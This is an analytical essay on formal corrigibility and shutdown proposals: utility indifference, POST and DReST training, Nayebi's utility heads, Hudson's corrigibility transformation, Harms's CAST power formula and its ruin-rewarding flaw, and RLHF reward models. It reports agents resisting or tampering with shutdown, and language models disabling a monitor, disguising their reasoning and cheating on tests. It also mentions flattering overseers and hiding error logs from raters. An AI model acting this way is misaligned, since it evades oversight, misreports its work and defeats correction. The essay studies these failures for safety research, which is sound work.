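Shah acknowledges that this defence depends on the model being right. He adds that nobody knows how to correctly specify the range of possible goals or how human behaviour reveals them, so assistance games do not solve alignment. A reader argued that an assistant that resists shutdown leaves much less room for error in those specifications, and Shah agreed. His position therefore no longer supports the informal claim that uncertainty makes a robot defer. It supports only the weaker claim that a robot with a correct model would defer when deferring is good for people, which offers no protection against mistakes in the model.

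Shah does not work on such algorithms. They need explicit probabilities over a vast range of possible goals, and he expects very capable AI to arrive through deep learning before anyone has good methods for that. In deep learning, training searches for a program that performs well, and designers control only how that program behaves on the training inputs. Many programs would behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them would keep track of their uncertainty about what people want.

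## Shutdown rules said to make agents indifferent or neutral

A robot in the off-switch game defers because the person's decision gives it information. Other proposals change how a shutdown counts in the agent's objective, so that the agent gains nothing by resisting one, whatever it believes about people. Researchers describe these agents as indifferent to the switch, neutral about how long they run, or corrigible. The formal definition of each word leaves out something a reader would expect from the word.

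### The wish list

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that tolerates, and preferably assists, many forms of outside correction, including attempts to alter it or turn it off. Such an agent does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least to report the damage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new subsystems.

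Soares and colleagues doubted that an agent would gain these habits from being uncertain about its goal. An agent that maximises the internal satisfaction of all humans, for example, would have reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. They also rejected penalties for deception, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the programmers' definition of deception does not cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

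They then reduced the problem to a single shutdown button and set five requirements for the agent's utility function, the function that scores outcomes:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
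5. Otherwise, it maximises its normal utility function.

The informal description includes repairing a broken shutdown button, but the five requirements do not. Later researchers who report which requirements their proposals meet use these five, so an agent could satisfy all of them and still ignore the button's severed wire.

### Utility indifference

The obvious objective uses the normal score if nobody presses the button and a separate shutdown score if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that this objective can fail in two ways. The agent will accept some loss to prevent a press if the shutdown score is too low, or to cause one if the score is too high, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to make the programmers press the button.

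Their remedy adapts an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. After a press, the agent receives the shutdown score plus a correction f, where

f = (expected normal score if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown score if somebody presses).

The agent calculates f separately for each action it could take before the press. If continuing is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, f is 8, and the agent gets 10 either way. Suppose people press a working button half the time, and the agent can block the button, which lowers its normal score by 1, or mend a broken wire, which lowers it by 0.1.

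| Action | Chance of shutdown | Expected score without f | Expected score with f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a working button alone | 0.5 | 6 | 10 |
| Block a working button | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Leave a broken wire alone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mend a broken wire | 0.5 | 5.95 | 9.9 |

The correction stops the agent from blocking the button, because blocking now gains nothing and lowers its score by 1. But mending the wire also gains nothing and lowers its score by 0.1, so the agent leaves the button broken. If taking the copper from a working wire added 0.1 to its score on its normal goal, the agent would even pull the wire out.

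Under the formula, an agent that is "indifferent to the button" will not give up any of its normal score to make a press more or less likely. It will therefore interfere with the button for even the smallest side benefit, although people usually take the phrase to mean that it will leave the button alone. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery. Making the machines stop on command takes a little extra work, and the agent will not do it, however severely the shutdown score penalizes machinery that keeps running, because the correction grows by exactly as much as the penalty and cancels it.

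Another flaw comes from the phrase "if nobody presses" in the formula. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the agent also receives 10 in compensation after a press. It therefore builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads.

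The formula therefore fully meets the first wish. It removes the agent's reason to give anything up to change the chance that the button is pressed, which covers much of the second and third wishes, but the arms violate both. It fails the fourth entirely. Soares and colleagues consider the fifth met if "otherwise" is read appropriately, though the agent pursues its normal goal as if nobody would ever press the button. They reported all of this, along with the unrealistic assumption that somebody can write down a correct shutdown score. They also wrote that researchers were "not even close" to formalising an agent that understands it might be flawed, so citing the paper as having shown how to make an agent corrigible contradicts it.

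Armstrong's original theorem concerned a simpler situation, in which people control an AI with explosives that a chance event would set off. He proved that under the corrected utility function, the AI's earlier decisions do not depend on how probable the event is. He recommended a quantum measurement as the event because its probability stays constant, whereas the probability that a person presses a button depends on what she sees and on what the agent does. Armstrong also expected that an AI indifferent to the explosives would most likely defect without seizing them, since a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. This is plausible, but his theorem doesn't establish it, and the reasoning would not apply to an AI that had some other use for the explosives. He warned that an AI able to redesign itself might undermine the scheme, for example by raising the value of defecting in worlds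 where the chance event never happens.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong extended this line of work to agents that learn over many steps, under the name "safe interruptibility". Their proposal defines a policy instead of a utility function. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes the agent as pursuing its original goal until it receives a shutdown signal, then shutting down. The result requires a model of the world that contains neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. An agent with such a model cannot plan to tamper with its shutdown button, but only because the model leaves the button out, so the guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that knows it has one.

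### Neutral about how long it runs

Elliott Thornley, who had earlier proved a theorem about when agents resist shutdown, proposed removing the comparison that gives an agent a reason to stay on. Under his rule, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent prefers one trajectory (a complete run) to another only if both last equally long. It can prefer three coins to one in a five-step run, but it has no preference between a five-step run and a two-step run.

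In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent that lacks preferences between runs of different lengths will "plausibly" not spend resources on making one length more likely than another, and so will "plausibly" not spend resources on resisting shutdown. They also propose training such agents with DReST, a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. To earn the most reward, the agent must vary the length at random and do well at whichever length it gets.

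Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents this way and scored them on two measures. If Pr(l) is the probability that a policy produces a run of length l, then

Neutrality = − Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l),

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (coins expected at length l) / (most coins possible at length l).

The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to postpone shutdown. For example, a short run might offer one coin and a long run three. Neutrality is highest when all run lengths are equally likely, and usefulness is highest when the agent collects as many coins as possible in the time it has.

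| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always long, taking every coin | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Either length with equal chance, taking every coin | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either length with equal chance, taking one coin | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The policy in the third row has perfect scores on both measures, but it collects a third fewer coins than an agent that always takes the long run. An agent that always stops early and never collects more than one coin also gets a perfect score for Usefulness. If the long run offered 99 coins, the policy in the third row would average 50, and its scores would not change.

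Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, bases an objection on this. He compares the agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and so doesn't pay. The man overlooks that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Likewise, the agent does its best for each possible length but ignores its influence on the length. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because a designer can always put more coins within reach of the longer run. He calls this a high "safety tax", meaning performance given up for safety.

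Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem. They note that their Usefulness differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which the expected number of coins captures better. Their agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on Usefulness than conventionally trained agents on grids not seen in training, depending on the learning algorithm. These scores show that the agents made better use of whatever time they had, but not that they collected more coins.

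Whether the loss in performance is justified depends on what causes resistance to shutdown. If an agent prefers long runs because they contain more coins, that same preference gives it a reason to stop anyone who tries to cut a run short, and removing that reason means giving up some coins. Thorstad thinks the preference can be conditional, as with a dog that would rather eat what it has found but drops it when told to. He asks only that an agent comply with shutdown requests when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. By that standard, an agent that extends its run while nobody objects does nothing wrong, and training it not to do so reduces performance needlessly. His objection is therefore strongest for people who already agree that such conditional obedience is not especially hard to produce.

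An agent can also raise its Neutrality by using resources to shift the odds of shutdown, which a neutral agent was supposed to avoid. Suppose that a run will end early nine times in ten if the agent does nothing. The Neutrality of doing nothing is about 0.47. If the agent uses resources to postpone shutdown often enough to make both run lengths equally likely, its Neutrality rises to 1. In the training grids the agent itself chooses the length, so an even split is reasonable evidence that it has no preference. The formula does not measure whether the agent would leave the odds alone when somebody else sets them.

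Another account by the team, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes a more direct test. Four language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred, a situation that had not come up in training. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower for the DReST models than for models trained on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower when influencing it would have gained them little. This is better evidence for the informal claim than any Neutrality score, though it shows only a reduction in the behaviour.

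Hudson argues that POST falls short of corrigibility even in theory, because an agent that compares only runs of equal length treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. For each length, the agent plans as though the run were certain to last that long, even when that would require the command to fail.

### Rewarding an agent for waiting

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* aims to satisfy all five wishes at once. The 2025 version claimed to offer the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility. The wording of the version published in February 2026 fits the mathematics much better. It claims the first complete formal solution "in the off-switch game" and states that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models.

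Nayebi's agent plays a version of the off-switch game in which it can also send the person messages. Its objective is a weighted sum of five scores, which he calls utility heads:

- Deference is +1 if the agent waits for the person's decision, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
- Switch access is 0, less any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
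- Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
- Caution is 0, less the average change in a set of other quantities that the designer wants left alone.
- Task usefulness is what the outcome is worth to the person, which always lies between −B and B.

The weights decrease down the list, with gaps large enough that no gain on a lower item can make up for a loss on deference. For example, if B is 1 and the caution score is either 0 or −1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet the theorem's conditions. Waiting scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even when the agent lies, has the greatest possible side effects and produces the worst outcome. Acting without asking scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so the agent always waits.

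The agent earns its deference point for choosing the option labelled "wait", whether the person then says yes or no. If she says no, the rules of the game turn the agent off, so its obedience comes from the rules. If we apply McDermott's renaming test and call the score "chose option w", a stranger could work out that the agent will choose w, but would have to read the rules to learn that this lets somebody stop it. In the original off-switch game, waiting followed from the value of the person's information, whereas Nayebi's designer puts it directly into the objective.

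The agent waits no matter how often the person errs or how little she can see, so it avoids the failures that Neth and Garber et al. found in agents that wait only when they expect a better outcome from waiting. The informal claim that it always asks first does follow from the specification.

The agent waits for permission even from someone who should not be deciding. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent with an example in which the person always says yes, the action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1. The agent waits, tells the truth, receives permission and takes the harmful action. To prove that the agent benefits people on average, Nayebi needs two more assumptions. The person must switch the agent off whenever what she knows should lead her to expect the action to be worse than shutdown, and immediate shutdown must not be harmful on average. The first assumption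 requires her to judge well, which is much of what the off-switch game already required.

The switch-access score had a more basic fault in the 2025 version. Nayebi defined the off switch as working if waiting and then receiving "off" leads to a shutdown state. But he also defined the shutdown states to include every state that this sequence leads to. Under these definitions, the switch works in every state, even one in which somebody has cut the wire, so the score is always 0. The vase robot with the blind camera had the same fault, since its penalty had the right name but nothing could trigger it. The 2026 version defines the shutdown states as those in which the agent is off, so a disabled switch can now change the score. The fault did not affect the proof that the agent waits, because that proof relied on the deference score.

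For games with many rounds, Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that an agent with imperfectly learned scores will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. The fourth wish, that any agents it creates also obey, holds because he defines the action of creating agents so that the new ones inherit the five scores. It is reasonable to ask this of a designer, but the inheritance does not result from the agent's good behaviour.

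The theorem also requires the safety margins to exceed anything that later rounds could add or take away. The weights alone can meet this requirement only if the discount factor γ, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one round later, is below 1/9. The appendix gives the limit as 1/3. Each margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. The margin for caution is never larger than the caution weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, because three of the other weights are larger. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be less than 1/9. An agent with such a low γ gives an outcome two rounds away less than 1/81 of its full value, so it barely plans ahead. For higher values of γ, the appendix relies on clipping the rewards, or capping their size.

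The promise of benefit over many rounds is weaker still. It applies when the lowest expected task score in any safe round is at least B. Since no round can score more than B, every safe round must achieve that maximum, and even then the formula allows no error in learning or planning. The one-round version allows a small error as long as the agent's safe behaviour has positive value on average.

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, he constructs an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if the program eventually stops. An algorithm that worked for every such agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The result applies only to methods that must work for all agents, including any that an attacker has rewritten,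 so it may still be possible to prove that a particular, well-designed agent is safe. Nayebi shows that checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, and he lists other ways to avoid the problem, including restricting which agents people may build.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML, 2026) gives a method for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one. Hudson writes that the resulting goal satisfies the first three of the 2015 wishes and the last, and that an extension covers the fourth. The paper's lay summary describes such a goal as one that allows updates "without hurting performance". An update here is any change of goal, including shutdown, that people send through a channel they have designated for it.

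The recipe first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so that it has no reason to use resources to prevent them. It then makes the agent maximize only the reward for its current action, and sets that reward to the long-run value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting updates.

Hudson illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a tile where a shutdown request may arrive, but can first detour to a button that blocks such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, a request arrives half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

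| Route | Response to a request | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct | Accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour | Refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour | Accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If a designer only forbids refusal, the agent does best by taking the detour. Under the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and accepts the shutdown request, which is what people wanted.

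The theorem applies to goals that place no value on which goal the agent has. Its claim about performance also assumes that an action has the same outcome whichever goal led the agent to take it. "Without hurting performance" means that, until the first update request arrives, the agent does as well by its original goal as before. This is a fair reading, since nobody expects an agent to keep working after it accepts a request to stop.

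The word "corrigible" is further from its formal definition. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same if its goal persisted through every designated update. An agent with such a goal accepts updates but otherwise acts as though they made no difference, so it would walk past the broken wire. Mending the wire lowers reward by 0.1 and adds nothing to the value the original goal would achieve if the agent refused updates, so the transformed reward for mending is 0.1 lower than for walking past. For the same reason, the agent would take the copper from a working wire if the original goal had a use for it. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the recipe does not strictly discourage blocking updates when the agent loses nothing by it, and advises designers to make sure that the agent always loses something. The paper also warns that an agent may prevent its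 own shutdown as a side effect of something else, and suggests combining the recipe with methods that make agents cautious.

The extension for the fourth wish penalises every action that creates an agent without a corrigible goal of the same kind. It assumes the designer has a list of those actions. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests that for now the list could be actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

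In grid experiments, agents trained on the transformed goal nearly always behaved as intended in a shutdown test where the alternatives almost never did. Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to almost none. They still cheated on about 92 per cent of the tasks, as the original goal of passing the tests encouraged. The theorem covers agents that maximise the transformed reward, but these models had only read a description of it, so the experiment shows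 that they follow such a description well. Hudson expects training models on the transformed reward to make the behaviour more robust, and leaves that test to future experiments.

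## An objective meant to produce obedience that rewarded ruin

Nayebi's and Hudson's agents each have a task as well as a reason to accept shutdown. In *CAST* (2024), short for Corrigibility as Singular Target, Max Harms proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but presented the proposal as his own. He argued that other goals give an agent reasons to resist correction, and that an agent that wants only to keep a person in control has no reason to protect itself from her. It would still do useful work, because following her orders is part of keeping her in control.

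Harms described corrigibility mostly through stories, but he also proposed a formula for it based on a measure of the person's "power". He expected an agent that maximised this quantity to be obedient and deferential even if it knew everything about what the person wanted. That would have solved the problem of fully updated deference that robots in assistance games face. Harms withdrew the formula in November 2025 after working through a toy problem at a reader's request and noticing that the formula rewards an agent for ruining the world.

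### How the formula measures power

Harms's informal idea was that a person has power over something if her values shape it through her actions. His example is a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the other dishes 5 per cent of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time and each of the other dishes 15 per cent of the time. Her dinner is worth 44.5 to her on average, compared with 13.3 if somebody with random tastes did the ordering. Alice's power over dinner is the difference, about 31, and it rises to about 57 if the servants never get an order wrong. But if they ignore her orders and bring the favourite they read from her face, her power is 0, even though she eats pizza every night.

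Harms wanted that zero. Servants who act on their own reading of Alice's mind leave her no way to correct them when they misread it. To get the zero, the formula has to separate what a person values from what her action suggests she values. Harms later simplified it by assuming that every action reveals exactly one system of values and that the AI can bring about any outcome it chooses. Under those assumptions,

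power = average over v and v′ of [ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ].

v and v′ are two systems of values, each of which gives every outcome a number. They are drawn independently from the same fixed probability distribution, which favours simple systems and doesn't depend on what the real person wants. The AI's rule, f, takes first what the person values and then the values her action expresses, and outputs an outcome. So f(v′, v) is what the AI brings about for a person who values v′ but acts like someone who values v, and f(v′, v′) is what it brings about when she acts on her own values. The v outside the brackets scores both outcomes.

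The first term is high if the AI carries out orders, even orders that don't match what the person values. Harms subtracted the second term as a baseline, so that a person whose actions made no difference would have a power of exactly 0. He fixed the probabilities in advance because an agent could otherwise raise its score by changing what people value, for instance by making their values more random.

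The complete measure of corrigibility multiplied the agent's contribution to the person's power by a second factor, which falls as the agent changes people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a blogger's summary of the proposal, describes the product as empowerment times low impact. This description is too broad, because the second factor covers only the impact on people's values. In the one-step model, the outcome comes after the person's values and action, so this factor does not penalise a terrible outcome.

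### Why ruin scores higher than obedience

A rule can score higher than obedience by behaving differently when its two inputs match. The inputs always match in the baseline and usually differ in the first term, so such a rule can lower the baseline while hardly touching the first term. Obedience had seemed best to Harms because the AI's rule receives v as its second input in the first term and can therefore serve it. In the baseline the rule never receives v, so it cannot set out to harm v in particular. Harms also reasoned that a rule that stopped serving its second input would risk lowering the first term.

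Suppose there are only two equally likely value systems, A and B. Each assigns 1 to its favoured outcome, 0 to the other's favoured outcome and −10 to ruin. The obedient rule always produces the outcome that the person's action indicates. The ruin rule does the same when her action doesn't match her values, but produces ruin when it does.

| v | v′ | Obedient rule | Ruin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
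| A | B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| B | A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| B | B | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

In the row where v is A and v′ is B, the first term concerns a person who values B but acts like someone who values A. Both rules give her A's favoured outcome, which is worth 1 under A. In the baseline, she acts on her own values. The obedient rule then gives her B's favoured outcome, worth 0 under A, while the ruin rule gives her ruin, worth −10 under A. Subtracting −10 adds 10 to the score. When v and v′ are the same, the two terms are equal and cancel, however bad the outcome is. The ruin rule scores 5.5, the highest score possible in this example, so it is an optimal policy.

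Real people usually act on their values, so they would get ruin. Harms pointed out that such an AI could easily ruin things by making itself incorrigible and turning as much of the universe as possible into garbage. He thought it might also torture people.

An AI can follow the ruin rule only if it knows what the person values independently of what she does. An AI that saw only her action could not tell whether it matched her values, and in this example it would score highest by obeying. So the formula fails for an AI with perfect knowledge, the case for which Harms had made his strongest claim.

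In 2024 Harms had called the formula "assuredly wrong" and had identified the subtracted term as a possible worry, though he wasn't sure how serious it was. He had also warned that putting such measures at the heart of training a very capable AI would be a grave mistake. Yet *CAST* also said that the measure solved the toy shutdown-button problem better than anything he had seen elsewhere. In June 2025, five months before Harms withdrew the formula, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) listed training on a formal measure of corrigibility among several methods to try, and cited the essay containing the formula. There is no sign that anyone trained an AI this way, and Harms noted in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work on his proposal had followed.

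### Attempts at a repair

The obvious fix is to drop the subtracted term and maximise the average of v(f(v′, v)). This reverses the ranking in the example. The obedient rule now scores 1 in every row, so it averages 1. The ruin rule scores −10 in two rows and 1 in the other two, so it averages −4.5.

If every action reveals one value system, as the simplification assumes, obedience is optimal under the patched formula however many value systems there are, but its advantage can be tiny. With a thousand equally likely systems of the same kind, a randomly drawn person acts on her own values only one time in a thousand, so the ruin rule scores 0.989 on average, compared with 1 for obedience. An exact maximiser would still obey, but a network trained to score nearly as well as possible could learn the ruin rule and score only slightly lower. It would then apply that rule to real people, who act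 on their values most of the time.

Harms distrusted the patch for a different reason, which is that people's words are often ambiguous. Suppose someone says something that a person with values A or a person with values B would say. Delivering either one's favoured outcome is then worth 0.5 on average. If both would give 0.9 to an outcome in which the AI gathers resources for later use, that outcome scores higher under the patched formula, even if nobody asked for it. Harms warned that if people with most value systems would want the AI to accumulate power on their behalf, it might do this incorrigibly until the ambiguity was resolved. The AI would still gain from helping the person to express herself clearly, since a clear order is worth 1. The original baseline prevented this problem, because when an action gives no information about the person's values, the two terms are equal and the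 agent gets no credit for the resources.

One reader thought the patched formula would probably be fine if "values" meant the fairly short-term goals a person might want fulfilled, and if a learned estimate of how common those goals are replaced the fixed probabilities. That would make an ambiguous request easier to interpret, but it relies on the estimate being right.

Harms's more complex alternative keeps a baseline but draws a third value system, v*, for it:

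average over v, v′ and v* of [ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v*, v′)) ].

The baseline now describes a person who values v* but acts like someone who values v′. Her action matches her values no more often in the baseline than in the first term, so the AI gains nothing by checking whether they match. In the example, obedience scores 0.5 and the ruin rule 0.25. Harms thought this change stopped the AI from exploiting its knowledge of people's values, but he objected that it made the formula even more complicated, kept the minus sign and did not seem to capture what power means.

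Subtracting the average rating can still do harm. Suppose we add a fourth outcome, rated 0.9 under A and −10 under B. When someone acts on A, delivering A's top-rated outcome contributes 1 minus its average rating of 0.5, which is 0.5. Delivering the new outcome contributes 0.9 minus its average rating of −4.55, which is 5.45. An AI asked for the best outcome under A would therefore deliver one that is slightly worse under A and terrible under B.

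A reviewer of *CAST* suspected that some repair would work and wanted someone to test the candidates. He suggested, among other fixes, subtracting only half of a term for "counterfactual values". He said this would prevent the ruin of the universe, though the AI could still accumulate resources and hand them to the user. If he meant halving the baseline in the simplified formula, his claim holds for two value systems, where obedience scores 0.75 and the ruin rule scores 0.5. With a third equally likely system of the same kind, the ruin rule scores higher, at 2.33 to 0.83.

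Harms adopted none of these versions and kept the formula only as a cautionary tale. He wrote that the most important lesson was "to not trust my math", and recommended extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for human values.

### Corrigibility without the formula

Harms still defends corrigibility as the single goal. He thinks it is much simpler than human values, so there is less to convey to the machine, and that mixing it with other goals risks giving the agent reasons to resist. He also expects a near miss to be easier to recover from, because an agent that is not quite corrigible might still let people correct it, while one with slightly wrong values could cause a catastrophe. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), he defended this approach as the most plausible way to build superintelligence without losing control of it, although he thinks it would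 be wiser not to build it yet. His opponent, Jeremy Gillen, formerly of the same institute, doubted that a sufficiently early attempt at it would make a superintelligent AI behave any better.

None of these arguments uses the formula, and some readers think losing it matters little. One reviewer, who considered the warning against mixing goals the most important part of the proposal, had paid little attention to the mathematics and could not see why it would be important under current ways of building AI. This is a fair reply about the choice of goal. But Harms had also claimed to have a measure that yields obedience in a simple shutdown problem, and that claim has lost its support. Anyone who now says an agent with this goal would obey is relying on the ordinary meaning of the goal.

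The remaining specification consists of descriptions and examples. Potham and Harms list traits such as accepting shutdown without resistance, reporting possible flaws and asking for advice before irreversible decisions. They also supply dozens of short stories for a language model to learn from. The stories replace "corrigibility" with an invented word, "anapartistic", because models associate "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning and balancing different people's interests. This resembles McDermott's renaming test, except that the new word comes with a definition and labelled cases.

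The cases convey a good deal that the formula left out. For example, an anapartistic agent told to shut down while painting a car asks whether it should first put the paint away. But it is hard to see how a single definition could produce all the labels. An agent that removes a rusty nail from a garage wall unasked, to protect the person from injury, counts as anapartistic, but one that buys her groceries unasked, because hunger would make her worse at correcting it, does not. The stated reason is that the agent might suggest a trip to the shop but would not act on her behalf "in this way". A reader can guess at the difference, and a model might learn to guess similarly, but the difference does not follow from the instruction to empower the person.

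### The attractor basin

Harms's second correction concerned the metaphor of a basin of attraction. In mathematics, this is the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place, as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. *CAST* applied the idea to imperfect agents, arguing that an almost corrigible AI has little reason to protect its flaws, so it should help its makers remove them, and successive versions should become truly corrigible. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier made a similar argument. Harms acknowledged from the start that an opposing force might make such agents less corrigible over time, and he did not know which would be stronger.

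Harms came to think that the picture of a basin had confused two kinds of distance. Two agents can be close in how corrigibly they behave, or close in the sense that a small change to the program turns one into the other. But a small change to the program might make an agent far less corrigible, and a small gain in corrigibility might require a very different program. Harms imagined a case in which neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. Judged by behaviour, the developers would be near the bottom of the basin, yet their next step would be to abandon the architecture and start almost from scratch. He now considers it a significant extra assumption that developers could always make progress through small adjustments, and his own plan had involved larger ones.

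One reader did not find this a strong objection. He argued that developers who make a large change just have to be careful to land in the basin again, and that large changes might not be necessary. Someone else asked how anyone could tell whether they were in it. The first reader also worried that flattering the overseers might earn slightly more reward than being corrigible. Ordinary training would then push a capable AI out of the basin, which he guessed was the more likely result. The reviewer who put little weight on the formula thought the advantage was real and important, but weaker and less reliable than the basin metaphor suggests.

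Gillen, who had persuaded Harms on this point, set out his own case in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares the developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will expose the leaks, but most of the work is predicting how the ocean will affect the ship differently, which requires a theory of waves, salt and rust. The ocean stands for the period after an AI has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about what it wants. Gillen argues that testing will soon remove every visible problem and leave the ones that only those conditions would reveal. Training makes this worse, because adding examples of a fault to the training data can hide the fault without removing its cause.

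Corrigibility should help here if the AI reports trouble as it arises. A reader asked why there could not be a middle stage in which the AI is starting to encounter a problem and still wants to flag it. Gillen agreed that there could be, but thought most such changes happen quickly. People who realise they don't endorse a habit, for example, usually realise it all at once. The reader replied that people often lose their religion in stages, with plenty of time for a pastor to notice, and Gillen called this a decent analogy. They did not settle how much warning developers would get, which depends on how the AI works inside.

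Gillen also points out that Harms's version of corrigibility drops a property that Yudkowsky treated as central: the agent "somehow understands that it may be flawed". In Harms's version, only the person needs to want the flaws fixed, and the agent goes along because it wants the person to be in control. This avoids having to define what the agent understands about itself, but it makes the agent's help only as good as the person's ability to notice what is wrong.

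Harms now has very little hope that developers with today's understanding would know what to look for. He expects they would end up with something that looks increasingly safe but isn't, though he thinks a good theory of how minds work could make gradual improvement possible. The reviewer replied that this is a criticism of current training methods, not of the choice of goal. That is true, but *CAST* had also presented slow, careful training as a possible path to a safe superintelligence, and Harms no longer expects that path to work without such a theory.

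## Reward models said to learn what people want

Harms wrote his agent's objective as a formula, but developers of language models more often fit an objective to examples. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person picks, and train a network called the reward model to score the picked answers higher. They then train a second network, the language model that users will interact with, to produce answers that score well. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and often describe its first half as learning human preferences.

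### What the fit fixes

The usual method relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard version. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being picked. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by lowering the average of

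log(1 + exp(r of the rejected answer − r of the chosen answer)).

A pair adds 0.13 to this sum if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so wrong rankings with large score gaps add the most.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. The difference also does not show why people chose as they did. If 75 of 100 raters pick answer A, the fitted model scores A about 1.1 higher than the other answer, whether every rater leans slightly towards A or three quarters of them love it and the rest think it harmful. The fit determines a difference in predicted approval among the raters who took part, given what they saw and what the developers told them to look for.

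The claim that a reward model learns what people want sometimes does follow from the specification. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result by Skalse and colleagues about raters who compare complete runs of an agent. Suppose that the raters see everything that happened, and that their choice probabilities depend on the total reward of each run through a formula of the Bradley–Terry kind. Then the full set of choice probabilities fixes the total reward of every possible run, up to a constant added to all of them. The constant does not affect which policy is best, so the comparisons determine the optimal policy. But the assumptions include unlimited data, a single set of preferences, mistakes that are random in a known way, and raters who miss nothing.

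### Raters who see only the log

Lang and colleagues drop the last assumption. In their main example, an assistant installs software, and the rater sees only the log. The assistant can redirect error messages where nobody will read them.

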